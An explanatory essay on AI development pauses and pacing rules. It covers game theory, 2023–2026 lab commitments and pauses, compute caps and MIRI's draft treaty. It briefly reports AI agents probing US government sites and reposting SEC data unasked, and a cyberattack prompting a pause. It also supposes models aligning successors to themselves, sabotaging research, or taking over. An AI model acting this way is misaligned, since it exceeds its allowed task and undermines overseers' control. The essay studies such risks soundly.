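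If A alone promises to hold whatever happens, B can go ahead and get 4. A gets 0, which is worse than if it had promised nothing. B may also doubt the promise, because A would gain a point by breaking it.

A conditional pledge changes B's choice. A promises to hold as long as inspectors confirm that B is holding, and to go ahead if they find it isn't. B now gets 3 by holding and only 1 by going ahead, so it holds. If B makes the same pledge, A has the same reason to hold.

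This works only if the inspectors catch cheating often enough. Suppose they catch a secret training run with probability *q*, early enough for A to respond. B's expected payoff from cheating is then 4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 only if *q* is above one-third. If going ahead alone were worth 100 instead of 4, because the winner would dominate its rivals permanently, the inspectors would have to catch about 98% of cheats.

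A government could instead fine any developer that goes ahead. In the original game, if the fine is worth more than one point, each developer does better by holding, whatever the other does.

Developers could also slow down in small steps and check on each other at each one. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Companies that all trusted the same risk assessments could slow down gradually, though a single defector could send everyone back to racing. Repeated rounds also won't deter a company that expects to win the race for good in one round, because it need not fear what its rivals do in the next.

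The payoffs are disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody gets the 4, because the first company to build superintelligence dies along with everyone else. A developer that believed this would hold without any promise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) considers a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. For that developer, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound if the developer is more careful than its rivals, but every developer can believe this about itself.

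### Promises from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause training if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Except in an extreme emergency, the promise did not depend on what rivals did, so it was close to A's lone pledge.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This looks more promising than a pledge by one company because rivals made it together. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had met them, and the agreement had no penalty for a breach.

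In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it might lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, but that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. The clause resembles the threat in A's conditional pledge, but lacks the agreement and inspections that could make B hold back. From such a clause, B would learn only that its own carelessness might make A less careful too.

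In the third version of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if other developers continued. It argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still planned to delay a dangerous model if it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors.

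In the game, Anthropic was refusing a payoff of 0. The obvious criticism is that it already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause is of little use if competition is enough to cancel it. Anthropic may be right that stopping on its own would not have made anyone safer, but its retreat gives rivals and governments a good reason to discount the next voluntary promise from anyone.

### The pauses of 2026

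In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, Amodei among them, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists criticisms of the request, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The game partly answers the second criticism, because any company can stop its own work but can't make the others stop theirs.

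On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. The company had written down only the second as a trigger in advance.

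A second pause followed in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

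These pauses show that a company can stop a training run despite commercial pressure. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, and the condition it gave for resuming was its own confidence. It also could not expect the government to make its rivals wait. According to Condon, President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

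Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. In the passage that StanislavKrym reprints, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

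One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check this if they can see the training schedule and are free to report on it.

The AI Futures Project questions how much the delay achieves even if it is genuine. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it has learned once pretraining starts. At the recent pace, METR's time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks but by less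 than 2% in three days.

Despite the estimate, the delay could still be useful. Better security would make the new model harder to steal however soon it arrived, and six weeks of alignment work might prevent a fault in it. But these benefits depend on how Anthropic uses the time, and the delay would give the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare.

### Rules that run on a clock or a meter

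Anthropic will have to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough. Westover thinks nobody can yet make that kind of judgement reliably. Other rules don't require it, because they limit something that inspectors can count.

One such commitment is a fixed waiting period. A company could use a finished model only for testing for, say, 30 days, so that testers had time to look for problems before anyone relied on it for real work. To check compliance, inspectors would need only the date when training ended and a record of the model's use. But the rule doesn't require the tests to be good, and the company can start using a dangerous model on day 31.

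Amodei proposes a narrower wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future ones. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

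Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects that if Anthropic continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, the same two milestones would arrive roughly two and four weeks later. A two-week wait would therefore achieve more than the six-week delay, because it applies to each new model.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for this work. The lag would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. One advantage of the rule is that it has the largest effect where AI speeds up research most. If AI contributes little, using an old model barely slows researchers down, so people who doubt that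 self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to object. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and companies could use an exemption for safety work to evade the rule.

A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor to check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research. A 15% cap would cut that by more than three-quarters and free the difference for customers and safety research. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of runaway progress by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

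Companies could evade a cap by paying another firm to generate training data, or by training on records of customers' conversations, so the AI Futures Project would forbid both. Because much safety research also makes models more capable, the group would require companies to publish nearly all the results and code from the computing power they set aside for safety. A company could still use that computing power for capability research, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

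A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company doubled its computing power every year, 15% of its total after two years would equal 60% of its total today. That is almost as much as the company in Larsen and Dean's example now uses for capability research.

### What is lost without a safety judgement

A rule that limits only the pace of development treats careful and reckless companies alike. The AI Futures Project therefore considers a limit on risk the best rule in theory. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and a company could advance faster by making its systems safer. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a compute cap would let the company carry on at the permitted speed.

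The group's illustrative limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or permanent loss of control) per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group acknowledges that this limit is enormously high, but chose it as what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, assuming a 75% risk if development went at full speed.

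A government could also abuse a rule that depends on judgement by telling the assessors to rate a company it disliked as too risky, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. A company could bribe an inspector to overlook a breach of a compute cap, but that would be easier to expose, because the company either exceeded the cap or didn't.

### A ban until conditions are met

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that would put the *Statement on Superintelligence* into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, so a developer could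 train a model of that size with approval. The planned model, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, would take 59 times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Better methods could make a small training run dangerous, so the agreement would also ban some AI research. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's own account, the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and the inspections could expose secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian power.

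Inspectors could enforce the limits on training by counting chips and operations, but somebody would eventually have to judge whether it was safe to lift the ban. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". He argues that green-lighting is harder to arrange internationally, because countries that don't trust each other might have to share their algorithms to assess a new system together. Under MIRI's draft, the halt would last as long as necessary, potentially decades. That would give researchers time to work out how to judge a system's safety before it is built, but they might not succeed.

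### What waiting costs

| Rule | If the risk is low | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case or risk limit | Little delay with good assessors, but strict ones could block safe models | Can stop a dangerous model, if assessors recognise it and resist pressure |
| Wait before internal use | A few weeks' less use of each model | Time to find faults, but no duty to fix them |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before AI research | Some delay to useful systems, less if AI adds little to research | A few months gained |
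| Nine-month lag | Researchers work with older tools | More time gained, especially if self-improvement is fast |
| 15% compute cap | Slower progress at every company, with more capacity for customers | About a year gained, probably too little |
| International ban | Possibly decades of lost benefits, and intrusive inspections | Could prevent the disaster, unless someone evades it |

Whether a delay would save lives overall depends heavily on the estimate of risk. As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year (an invented figure), so a year's delay would lead to a million deaths. There are about eight billion people, so the delay would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than one in 8,000. Ball puts the risk of a deadly takeover at one in 10,000, so even a delay that removed all of that risk would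 cause more expected deaths than it prevented. Tegmark puts the risk at 90%, so a delay would only need to remove about one part in 7,000 of it.

The delay could also last longer than anyone intended. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress in the short run depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive once lost, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter". If a one-year pause led to a 30-year winter, the pause would have to lower the risk by about one in 270 to be worthwhile. This worry is reasonable for a long ban but weaker for short delays. According to ABC News, Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

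Rivals may also use the time to catch up. Estimates of how long China would need if the United States stopped alone range from about six months, in MIRI's draft, to about a year, in the AI Futures Project's post. The second estimate is longer because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods, and a pause would leave them less to copy. Poor security further reduces what a developer loses by slowing down, since a lead matters little if a rival can steal the model.

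### A later trigger or a slower pace now

OpenAI favours triggers. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, with perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

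Shared limits are better than a lone pledge, because a company that held back would know that its rivals had promised to do the same. But Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The analysis *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that a perplexity score could show when a model needs more scrutiny, but reviewers would still have to decide whether people could monitor the model well enough. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the education researcher Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

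A vague trigger can also pass without anyone acting on it. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it got closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement. Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that such self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Nobody had defined "closer", so no company had broken a promise by continuing.

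Amodei thinks AI development should now slow down but not stop. According to the September essay, a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because it seems possible to build it safely. The November essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that powerful AI couldn't be built safely. This is an if-then commitment triggered by the company's own belief, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

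Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", or making sure people can restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that they must. If people accept that survival might depend on slowing down but oppose having the means to do so, they are in effect planning to die if it does. This is a good argument for preparing to stop, but it does not settle when to stop. Carlsmith also warns that restraint can do harm by concentrating power, giving ground to authoritarian regimes or provoking a backlash. Restraint also may not last, because secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect than large collections of chips, and each improvement in algorithms makes hidden chips more useful.

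The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development now. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht is more open to controlling the speed of development, but complains that nobody has settled what that would mean in practice.

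The group was more divided in its earlier post. All its members wanted to slow down sharply once AI could fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some thought that starting to slow down immediately would clearly help, while others expected it to make little difference. An extra month is more useful later, because the danger is greater by then and better AI systems can help with safety research. If the United States can give up only about a year, it makes sense to save much of that time for later.

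Saving a pause for the right moment is difficult because someone has to recognise that moment. The group warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated software engineering, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. If agreement took six months, time horizons would have grown more than threefold at the recent pace. A government could reduce this danger by making companies practise now, with a short waiting period and audited reports on their use of computing power. Neither would be much of a burden if the risk turned out to be low, and inspectors would already be in place if a tighter limit became necessary.
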